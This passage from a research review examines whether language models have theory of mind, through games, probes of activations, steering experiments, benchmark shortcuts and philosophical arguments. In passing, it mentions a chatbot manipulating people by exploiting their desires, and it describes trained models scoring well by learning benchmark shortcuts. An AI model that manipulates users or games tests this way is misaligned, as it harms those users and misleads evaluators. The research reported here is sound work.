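Asking for a prediction may have helped partly by getting models to stop making the same choice every time. Players who changed their choice more often generally earned more. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be. This suggests that the improvement was not simply another case of unused ability.

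In the second game, people and GPT-5 played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs that reason at different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. But people had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had no time limit and every prompt included a record of the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger. The record could explain much of GPT-5's lead, because the game depends on spotting patterns in an opponent's moves.

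The researchers also fitted mathematical descriptions of different strategies to the players' choices. In the inspection game, the description that included second-order beliefs fitted both people and GPT-5 best. Simulated players using it worked, switched choices and earned about as much as real people did. The simulation of GPT-5 also matched how much GPT-5 worked and earned, but it switched choices in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself. The description therefore leaves out something about how GPT-5 plays, and even a perfect fit to its choices would not show how it made them.

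### Whether good players model their opponents

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this more directly with a game of hide-and-seek. Each player picks one of two options. The seeker wins if the picks match, and the hider wins if they don't. The opponents are programs. Some of them form beliefs about what the other player will do, and the researchers can read those beliefs exactly at any point.

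Researchers gave GPT-5.4 the records of games in progress and asked it how likely the opponent thought a given move was. Its answers were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering "50%" would have been off by about 11. That baseline is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs stayed close to 50%. But a predictor trained specifically on this game did better from the same records, so the records do contain usable information.

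In a separate test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 36 times when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 52 times when the researchers supplied the true belief. Using a belief was much easier for it than inferring one from what the opponent had done. The supplied belief makes the choice simple, though, since a seeker who knows that the hider expects a search on the left can just look on the right.

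Xie and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then played better against the opponent used in training, but its reports of that opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than a constant guess. With only two options, any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the same move, so a player can win more often even if its estimates remain poor. Good results in repeated games, including GPT-5's, are therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind. The researchers call for tasks in which tracking beliefs and following a simpler rule lead to different moves.

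*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a coordination game. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and have to pick the same word without communicating. Say one is a chef and the other a surgeon, and the words are "oven", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "knife" is the natural choice because it suits both. If the chef knows the partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the chef, both should pick "scalpel". If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect them to settle on "time", which has nothing to do with either job. The words are the same in all three conditions but the best choice differs, so a fixed preference for one type of word can't succeed in all of them.

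Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the 13 other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games, often because the player who knew more didn't consider what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. The usual mistake was to pick a word from the player's own profession, as if the partner would think of it too.

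Gemini's results in the first two conditions are good evidence that it can use what a partner knows. The study tested no people, so this evidence doesn't depend on a human group being typical, but the third condition is harder to interpret as a result. A chef who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon and sensibly choose "knife". A model that avoids "time" may likewise have read more into the list than the researchers intended, or it may have misjudged its partner.

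These settings are all artificial, and the other party is easier to understand than a real person. The target in MindGames takes everything at face value, Slater and colleagues' characters never refuse to leave a room, and the opponents in the repeated games follow fixed formulas. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may be better at detecting when beliefs matter. Testing that would require tasks like the one about Mary, where the question doesn't mention what she knows, paired with matching stories in which she has seen the mould.

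## Whether one consistent model of minds lies behind the answers

Someone who realises that Mary can't see the mould will say that she is unaware of it, expect her to pay for the chips, and find it reasonable when she does. All three answers follow from one idea of how people think and act. A model that gives only the first answer may have no single idea behind its answers, and may instead have learned separately how writers describe what characters know and how they describe what characters do.

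Psychologists who call theory of mind a theory mean that it is a connected set of assumptions about what causes behaviour. People act to get what they want, given what they believe, and they avoid needless effort. You can use these assumptions to predict what someone will do from their beliefs and desires, or to infer their beliefs and desires from what they do. If Ana wants coffee and thinks the nearest café is closed, you can predict that she will walk to the next one. If she wants coffee but walks past the nearest café, you can infer that she thinks it is closed or dislikes its coffee.

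This is the classic account of how people understand each other, but Hu and colleagues mention two alternatives. People might imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or they might learn direct links between visible behaviour and mental states. A model that lacks a theory could therefore still work like people in some respects.

### Fruit in a box and films at a festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's answers are consistent with a single theory of mind. In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket in the opposite corner of the room, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open.

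The researchers asked about all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities of "box" and "basket". They compared these with the predictions of six simple sets of rules. The fullest set uses what Jason believes, what he likes and how far he has to walk. The others leave something out. For example, one uses only the walking distance, so it always predicts the box.

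GPT-4o's answers matched the fullest rules best. Those rules are fairly easy to match, because they predict the box for 23 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, or 85%. In the other four, Jason has a reason to cross the room, because he thinks that the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. But GPT-4o's answers matched the rule that always predicts the box less well, so it must have correctly predicted the basket in some of those four.

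The other setting is a foreign film festival. The character doesn't speak the language and can go to a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or a mixture, and the drawback is waiting instead of walking. Every question about fruit has a counterpart about films, so Muchovej and colleagues expected a model with a single theory to give nearly the same answers in both settings.

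GPT-4o's answers again matched the fullest rules best, though less closely than before. The table gives the correlation between its answers in the two settings.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

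Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds that it applies across situations. The low figures are weaker support for this than they seem, because the two settings aren't quite equivalent. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that holds both, but a festival visitor who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a mixed film. The visitor could sensibly decide not to wait 90 minutes for a mixed film, and to skip one that is about to start if a pure action film comes later. Someone who followed both policies, and otherwise reasoned exactly as the fullest rules do, would answer differently in the two settings in only four of the 27 combinations. But nearly all the other answers are "box" or "5 minutes", so the correlation between that person's two sets of answers would be just 0.41. GPT-4o's 0.48 is therefore compatible with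 a single model of minds.

The low figure for likes, too, may not be a sign of inconsistency. The character usually takes the nearer or earlier option regardless of which he likes, so his choice often reveals little about his tastes. GPT-4o's answers then have to depend on general assumptions about what people like, which could reasonably differ between oranges and romance films.

The high figure for beliefs may be just as misleading. The prompts for those questions described what was really in the containers or on the screens. If GPT-4o tended to answer that the character believed the truth, its answers would match across the two settings without any reasoning about what he could know.

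### Whether predictions and inferences agree

Muchovej and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with itself inside each setting, which avoids the problem with mixed films. As in the example of Noor's latte, how much an action reveals about someone's beliefs or desires depends on how probable the action is under different ones. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o's own predictions of actions to calculate what it should infer, and compared the results with what it did infer.

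They added a more lenient check for a model that doesn't handle probabilities this way. They added the belief or desire that GPT-4o had inferred from an action to the story, then tested whether GPT-4o predicted that action. If GPT-4o says Jason walked because he dislikes apples, it should predict that he will walk when the story includes that dislike.

GPT-4o fell well short of full agreement on both checks in both settings. This is better evidence against a single theory than the comparison between fruit and films, because the lenient check doesn't require human-like answers. A model with a bizarre theory of behaviour would pass if it used the same theory for its predictions and inferences. But Muchovej and colleagues overstate the result when they call GPT-4o's predictions and inferences "unrelated", since imperfect agreement doesn't show that. People's answers might not agree perfectly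 either, and the study has no human results for comparison.

The researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November of that year. They expected other models to perform similarly, but there seems to be no published repeat on a newer one. The result may well be out of date, because a reasoning model could work through such small puzzles step by step. But there is a hint that some inconsistency persists. When GPT-5 had to plant beliefs by moving people and objects, it often achieved goals about which it had just answered a question wrongly.

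### Asking for every character's beliefs

A single question tests only a small part of what a model has understood about a story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Since Bob missed the move, he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box.

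*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list everything each character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It used 895 stories from ToMBench, with about 25 reference statements per story. In a separate task, the models received these statements and labelled each on seven points, including whether it is true, how the character came to believe it, and whether others share it.

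The best model labelled 86% correctly but scored only 62% on listing. The listing score (F1) penalises both missing and extra beliefs. A model that lists 20 beliefs, 14 of which match a reference list of 25, gets 2 × 14 / (20 + 25), or 62%. Scores dropped when models had to go from the facts of a story to how each character interpreted them. In the labelling task, models had particular trouble working out who had access to which information.

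A score of 62% may be better than it sounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged which statements matched. The researchers had first checked Claude against human annotations of 21 other stories. Two careful readers could still disagree about which 25 beliefs matter in a short story, so some of the "missing" beliefs may only reflect a different choice. People can also follow a story without being able to write such a list. The labelling results are easier to interpret because everyone labels the same statements.

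### Reading beliefs off the network

A model might produce even a complete list of beliefs in a different way from its other answers. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce the answers. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" appeared earlier.

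A probe is a small separate program built to predict a fact about the story from these numbers. It usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on some stories and test the probe on others. If it predicts well on those other stories, the activations contain information about that fact in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

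Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They used the stories about Noor, whose coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk, and added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." Some probes predicted whether the statement was true, and others predicted whether Noor would believe it. Many heads contained enough information to predict the truth. Most probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

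Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents its own view of the facts separately from Noor's. Whether Noor would accept the statement depends on the combination of which milk it mentions and whether she saw the swap, so the network must have brought the two together somewhere. A 2025 study, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, used scenes from a simple grid world and found heads with similar information in a model that processes video.

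### Why a successful probe proves little

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, argue that people read far too much into results like these. They were responding to a widely shared claim that Llama 2 had learned a map of the world, based on a probe that could recover the coordinates of places from its activations. They fed a small, untrained network data about places, with distorted coordinates mixed in among many random numbers, and a probe still recovered a rough map.

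They got a similar result from a standard statistical method that compresses data into its main patterns of variation. When they applied it to interest rates on US government bonds, it produced two numbers that closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists use that gap to judge where the economy is heading, but nobody thinks the method understands economics.

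In a further test, Altmeyer and colleagues used a language model trained to classify statements by central bankers. A probe could predict inflation to some extent from the model's activations. The researchers then made up sentences about the number of birds, including a warning of "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation when the sentences described birds multiplying and lower inflation when they described birds dying out, though the effect was weaker than for sentences about prices.

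Some of these examples count less than others against the work on Noor. The untrained network received the coordinates as part of its input, so the probe only had to recover them. By contrast, the stories don't include what Noor would think of the statement. But an untrained network can combine its inputs in useful ways by chance, so it would help to know how well a probe does on an untrained copy of Mistral.

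The case of the birds also suggests testing a probe on something that can be out of date but has no beliefs, such as a printed bus timetable. A probe fitted only to stories about beliefs may respond to something broader, such as any outdated information. If it responded to the timetable as it does to the story about Noor, it would not be detecting beliefs as such.

### Changing the network to see what happens

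A probe also can't show whether the information it finds in the activations affects the model's answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this correlational evidence with activation patching, which tests for causes. Researchers run a model on two versions of a story, for example one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she doesn't, and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes to fit the version the activations came from, the copied activations help determine the answer.

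Zhu and colleagues intervened differently. They identified the direction in which activations tend to differ when Noor would accept a statement that is actually false. While the model answered questions, they pushed the activations of the most informative attention heads in that direction or, for comparison, in random directions. They tested Mistral-7B and a model of the same size from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

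| Model | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random push | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief push | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random push | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief push | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The random push hardly changed the answers, so the belief direction has some influence on them. Pushing along that direction nearly doubled the share of stories on which Mistral got both versions right, but left DeepSeek's share almost the same. It made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken, which improved its answers on one version and worsened them on the other.

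Better evidence for a single theory of mind would be that a model uses the same internal state to answer several kinds of question. Zhu and colleagues found a direction in Mistral's activations using questions about beliefs, then shifted the activations along it while the model predicted actions. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 26% to 33%. When it had to infer beliefs from actions, the share rose from 16% to 22%. DeepSeek also improved at predicting actions, but not at inferring beliefs from them. This is modest evidence that predictions and inferences partly depend on shared information, at least in Mistral.

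#### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interventions to work out the steps a model takes to find an answer. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object and may not know what the other has done. When asked what one of them believes, the model first retrieves an internal tag for the relevant state. It then uses the tag to look back at the story and retrieve the word for that state. If the story says that one character can watch the other, a further lookup updates the watcher's belief with what the other did.

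This is a recognisable procedure for keeping track of who knows what, and it gives different answers for different characters for the right reason. It is hard to describe that as repeating a remembered plot. But the stories are simple and of one type, and keeping track of beliefs is only one part of a theory of mind. The procedure doesn't explain how beliefs, wants and costs combine to produce an action, which GPT-4o had to work out for Jason.

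Interventions such as patching also have limits. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that patching shows what contributes to an answer in one set-up but doesn't fully explain the model's method. Results can change considerably depending on which stories researchers choose and how they measure the effect.

### Parts shared with understanding hints

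If a model has a general understanding of minds, it should use it both to answer questions about beliefs and for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with hints and irony. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether the two abilities depend on the same parts of a network.

Researchers first compared the scores of 48 open-weight models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. The models' average scores on the two kinds of questions had a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on general language tests did, so knowing English doesn't fully explain the link.

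The researchers used a method from brain research to look inside 20 of the models. They compared activity during stories that require thinking about minds with activity during similar stories that don't. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them. In a matching one, a bus company changes its times and old printed schedules stay in circulation. A belief probe needs this kind of control. They then selected the units, or single positions in the activations, whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story. They set these units to zero, up to 1% of all units, and repeated the tests.

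When the researchers switched off the units that had shown a difference, accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics. It fell more than when they switched off the same number of units that had shown no difference. Accuracy on the general language tests did not clearly fall. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe this as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share parts of the network.

The evidence is only suggestive, because the specific effect was small. The published estimates seem to imply that a model scoring 60% on theory of mind would fall to about 54% with the selected units switched off, and to about 55% with the comparison units switched off. Most of the loss would then occur whichever units were switched off. The loss on pragmatics was also not reliably larger than the loss on the language tests. Switching off the units selected with stories about what speakers mean, which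 should have affected pragmatics most, didn't have the predicted effect.

The shared units may not be specific to minds either. Switching them off did similar harm to performance on an entity-tracking test, in which a model only has to remember where things are after a series of changes. Following the Sally–Anne story also requires that skill. So these results are consistent with either a general ability to track where people and objects are or a distinct understanding of people.

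### Training a model on theory of mind

If models lack a general theory, developers might try to teach them one. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded when its final answer is right. This has worked well for mathematics. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried this method on Qwen2.5-7B with three sets of theory-of-mind questions.

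On FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave, training raised the model's score from 27% to 91.5% on the questions it trained on. But when the researchers asked it to list the characters who knew a certain fact from the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the 43% it scored before training. On OpenToM, a set of stories that no version trained on, every trained version scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model.

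Hi-ToM is a set of computer-generated stories with up to four layers of belief. The table compares the untrained model's results on it with those of a version trained on questions with one, two or three layers.

| Layers of belief | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 (not in the training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

After training, the model did best on the questions that should be hardest. Sarangi and Salam suspected a shortcut, and Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found one in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. A model can usually answer where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are by naming the place where they were when Nathan left. This rule ignores Emma and Jack, yet it gives the right answer to 99% of the questions with three or four layers of belief.

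Zhong and colleagues looked for such rules in eight popular tests, partly by asking a language model to suggest them. Four of the tests had serious shortcuts, including ToMi, which several of the false-belief studies used, and FANToM, on which Hendrycks and colleagues partly based GPT-5's full marks for theory of mind. Zhong and colleagues consider the shortcuts a smaller problem when researchers use the tests only for evaluation.

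Training on a flawed test can make a model worse at others. After training on ExploreToM, one of the four flawed tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 95% on it, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%. Zhong and colleagues got better results when they trained the same model on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts. With reinforcement learning and written reasoning, its score on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 71%, but it rose only to 63.5% when they trained the model to give the right answers without reasoning.

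The researchers also reversed the right answers by making small changes to the stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the model trained to reason fell from 89% to 81%, while the one trained on answers alone fell from 83% to 66%. The model trained to reason had therefore learned to depend more on the details that matter, although the researchers may not have found every shortcut.

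The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Sarangi and Salam trained on three tests that all turned out to have shortcuts, and their model learned little beyond those shortcuts. Training on better material, with reasoning, seems to teach a little that carries over to new questions. The model trained on OpenToM gained 43 points on OpenToM itself but improved only from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations without known shortcuts.

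## What a passed test can show about understanding

Even if a model passed every test described so far, including the altered stories and the one about Mary's mouldy chips, researchers would still disagree about whether it understood people. In February 2023 Kosinski argued that either a model that passes false-belief tests has theory of mind, or psychologists need to re-examine, and perhaps scrap, tests they have relied on for 40 years. According to Ullman, Kosinski chose to credit the models with theory of mind, though Kosinski's published paper leaves the decision to the reader.

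### Why the same test might work for children and not for models

Ullman first replied that GPT-3.5 hadn't really passed, since it failed his altered stories. He expected later models to do better, so he added an argument that would hold even if a model got a perfect score. People judge minds partly by what they know about how the behaviour was produced. It is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not to ignore a recording of the same words. Similarly, a right answer about Sally can be good evidence of understanding in a child but poor evidence in a model, because the model has processed far more text and is probably built very differently.

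It is fair to treat a pass as stronger evidence of understanding in a child than in a model, because a right answer is informative only if someone without the ability would probably have got it wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that anyone who understands beliefs passes a test 95% of the time. A young child who doesn't understand them tends to name the object's real location and passes only 10% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the child understands by 9.5. A model that doesn't understand beliefs but has learned the plot might pass 90% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that it understands by only about 1.06.

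The argument assumes that children have no good shortcut of their own for passing the tests, which Fabricius disputes. So some child psychologists doubted what the tests measure for reasons unrelated to language models.

Researchers can check by experiment whether adults' answers to a theory-of-mind test reflect more than word statistics. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains how to use a model as a baseline for what word statistics alone would predict. None of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested fully accounted for people's answers to false-belief stories. Adults who read these stories therefore seem to do something that those models don't capture, which is a reason to keep using the test with people.

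### How much is known about what models do

Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr to explain what is and isn't known about language models. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The two sides disagree about the procedure a model uses to answer a question about Sally. Engineers know the model's training objective, its hardware and the arithmetic that turns input into output, but they mostly don't know what procedure that arithmetic amounts to, because training sets billions of numbers automatically.

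Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" therefore does little to settle whether it understands people. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a mechanical explanation rules out one in terms of beliefs only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. Activity in your neurons explains why you reached for a cup, but your wanting coffee may explain it too. They add that next-word prediction can't explain why one model passes a test with an altered story and another fails, because both models predict the next word. The hypothesis that a model relies on a familiar plot can be tested by changing the plot, since the model should then fail.

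Two of the four researchers work at Google and also contributed to Street and colleagues' study, which credited GPT-4 with adult-level performance. Their argument is still sound, but it applies more to the slogan than to Ullman. He tested for a specific shortcut, and the amount of text a model has processed affects how likely it is to have learned one.

Ullman also says that someone could in principle deny theory of mind to a model that passed the classic tests and every variation. But he thinks computers could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, and he points to existing programs that infer people's goals and beliefs. If a sceptic's doubts rest on how a model works, further evidence about how it works can remove them. Prakash and colleagues provided such evidence when they found that a model looked up what each character could know, though the stories were very simple.

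Evidence can count against the sceptical view unless its defenders dismiss every such mechanism as mere calculation. But outsiders cannot supply the evidence Ullman's argument requires for closed models such as GPT-4.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Ullman and colleagues use notation to separate two questions. People observe an action *A* and infer a mental state *M*. For example, when Mary carries the mouldy chips to the cashier, people infer that she doesn't know about the mould. The computation that takes them from the action to the mental state is *f*, so *f*(*A*) = *M*. A model given the same action uses its own computation, *f*′, and produces *M*′.

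Behaviour matching means that the model's behaviour, *M*′, equals the human's, *M*. Computation matching means that the computation behind the model's behaviour, *f*′, equals the human one, *f*. The robot that raises its arm at the sight of a red dot matches a child's behaviour in the mirror test, but not the computation behind it. When some researchers say that a model has theory of mind, they mean something stronger still, that *f*′ relies on a connected theory of behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues looked for such a theory in GPT-4o.

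Hu and colleagues use this distinction to explain how both sides' results can be correct. GPT-4 could have matched people's answers on many standard stories, as most favourable studies report, by using a method that differed from people's and failed on the unusual stories that critics wrote.

This explains much of the conflict but not all of it. An altered story also tests behaviour. If GPT-3.5 answers that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag and a reader answers popcorn, *M*′ differs from *M*. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how wide a range of stories a model has to get right. Questioning also could not distinguish two computations that gave the same answer to every possible question.

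Matching people also differs from being right. A model that matched Strachan and colleagues' participants perfectly would fail half of the altered stories.

The computation-matching standard is hard to apply because psychologists still disagree about what *f* is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when activity spread across a network counts as "the same" as a symbolic description of human thought. They also note that people sometimes use lookup tables. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56, and a psychologist who has read the Sally–Anne story many times probably remembers its answer too.

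In *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, a review published in Chinese, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare the neural basis and development of theory of mind in people and in models. They conclude that models perform much as people do but use fundamentally different internal processes. Those differences are real, but on Marr's scheme two systems made of different parts can follow the same procedure, as a mechanical and an electronic calculator may do. Muchovej and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the procedure by checking whether GPT-4o's predictions agreed with its inferences.

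### Turing, Dennett, Searle and Block

Philosophers argued about what behaviour can prove long before language models existed. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing pointed out that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, and rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

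Kosinski draws on Turing to argue that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. That is right for some purposes. If a chatbot manipulates you by exploiting your desires, it hardly matters whether it truly understands them. But the difference matters for predicting what a model will do next, because a model that relies on a shortcut will fail where the shortcut doesn't work.

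Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that does whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. This works well for a chess program if you assume that it wants to win and has noticed your threat. On Dennett's view, if such predictions are reliable, the system has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Dennett's stance makes it fairly easy for a machine to have beliefs, but theory of mind requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, which the chess program may lack. Taking this stance towards a model can even count against the model. If GPT-4o believes that Mary doesn't know about the mould, we should expect it to predict that she will pay for the chips, but it often predicted the opposite.

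John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is an argument against judging understanding by behaviour. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those he receives. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics answered with the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper may understand Chinese. Searle responded that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

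Kosinski accepts that nobody in the Chinese room understands Chinese but thinks the comparison with neural networks is misleading. He imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. No operator knows Chinese, yet Kosinski thinks the replica as a whole would understand it. He argues that if the replica were built up from a single room, theory of mind would have to appear at some point, and he asks whether current models have reached that point.

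At most, this shows that parts without understanding can form a whole that understands. It doesn't show where GPT-4 lies between a single neuron and a brain. Searle had also rejected the premise in 1980, arguing that a man operating water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker wouldn't understand Chinese either. His argument doesn't help interpret the experiments, because it applies as much to a model that never makes a mistake as to one that fails Ullman's stories.

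Ned Block's 1981 argument, which Ullman cites, is closer to this dispute. Block imagined a machine whose builders had written out every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. It would pass Turing's test for an hour, but the only intelligence involved would be its builders'. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on what produces it.

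Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a 100-word conversation had ten sensible options for each word, the table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model is far too small to work this way, so it must use a more compact method. But false-belief stories with two containers vary much less than conversations do, and a modest number of learned patterns could cover most of them. Block's argument is therefore a much better reason to doubt understanding in a model that scores high on 40 such tasks than in one that deals well with many people over a long time.

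### Parrots and two kinds of competence

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings words together based on how often they appear together in its training data, without regard to meaning. They wrote that the text isn't grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

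Grzankowski and colleagues reply, much as Kosinski does, that predicting text might teach a model to represent people's intentions. Training on human ratings might also teach it to estimate what readers want. These are only possibilities, but experiments have since made the strong form of the parrot claim hard to defend. Some networks carry information about what a character in a story believes, and changing that information changes the networks' answers. There is less evidence that models keep track of the person they are talking to, and in the persuasion game o1-preview seldom asked its partner anything.

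In 2023, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They argued that models had largely mastered formal competence but that their functional competence was patchy.

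Part of their case comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that process language are largely separate from those people use to think about other minds, and some patients who have lost most of their grammar after a stroke can still pass false-belief tests. This fits poorly with Kosinski's appeal to overlapping brain regions. But an ability that is separate from language in the adult brain might still be learnable from text. The separation is therefore a stronger reason not to mistake fluency for understanding than to think that models can't acquire understanding.

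### What research on animals suggests

Scientists who study animals have long had to deal with test-takers that behave cleverly but can't explain how. In a July 2025 letter in *PNAS* about Kosinski's paper, Pang and colleagues bring up Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do.

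Pang and colleagues concede that the rule may lack justification, but they warn against "association-blindness". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes used this term in 2012 for the failure to consider that learned associations might explain complex behaviour. She called the opposite error "simple-mindedness", the assumption that association is always a better explanation of an animal's behaviour than more complex thinking.

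It isn't obvious how to apply Morgan's canon to a model. Memorising thousands of stories would be harder for a child than understanding that Sally is wrong, but memorising text is easy for a language model. Recall is therefore a simpler explanation for the model's correct answer than for the child's. This supports Ullman's point that the same answer can mean different things depending on who gives it.

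Pang and colleagues propose testing models on stories that follow radically different patterns from published ones, since changing the names and objects isn't enough. They also suggest using transparent containers, by analogy with the "goggles experiment" on chimpanzees. In this experiment, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, and researchers then observe how it behaves towards someone wearing them. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone act in either pair, so it has no learned association to rely on and must draw on its own experience of seeing.

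The analogy is loose because a model trained only on text has no experience of seeing, and the texts from which it learned about glass and clear plastic often also describe how people act around them. Pang and colleagues think that if a model wrongly infers a false belief about a transparent container, this would indicate that its developers had explicitly trained it on theory-of-mind tasks. But a model could learn to make the same mistake from Sally–Anne stories in ordinary training data, and people sometimes make it too.

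Kosinski had already answered part of the letter's argument in his paper. He regards exposure to stories about mistaken people as central to his hypothesis, because children also seem to learn about minds from stories and from situations in which people disagree. In his interview with PsyPost, six months before the letter, he said one could also describe human intelligence as "just" pattern recognition.

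A model may pass a test only because it has learned a pattern, but it matters which pattern. A model that has learned only that people look where the object isn't will fail the true-belief controls. But anyone who had learned that people look where they last saw the object, along with similar patterns about hearing, forgetting and being lied to, would know a good deal about people.

### Proposed standards for testing

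Much of the recent advice on testing comes from the branch of psychology that deals with measuring traits nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies its categories to tests of language models. Here is how they might apply to theory of mind:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of the ability? | The Sally–Anne story is plainly about a belief |
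| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the ability? | False-belief stories leave out emotions and hints |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with those on similar tests? | Transfer and contents tasks should rank models alike |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from those on unrelated tests? | The ranking should not simply follow skill at arithmetic |
| Criterion | Do scores predict something that matters outside the test? | Good scorers should explain things better to a beginner |

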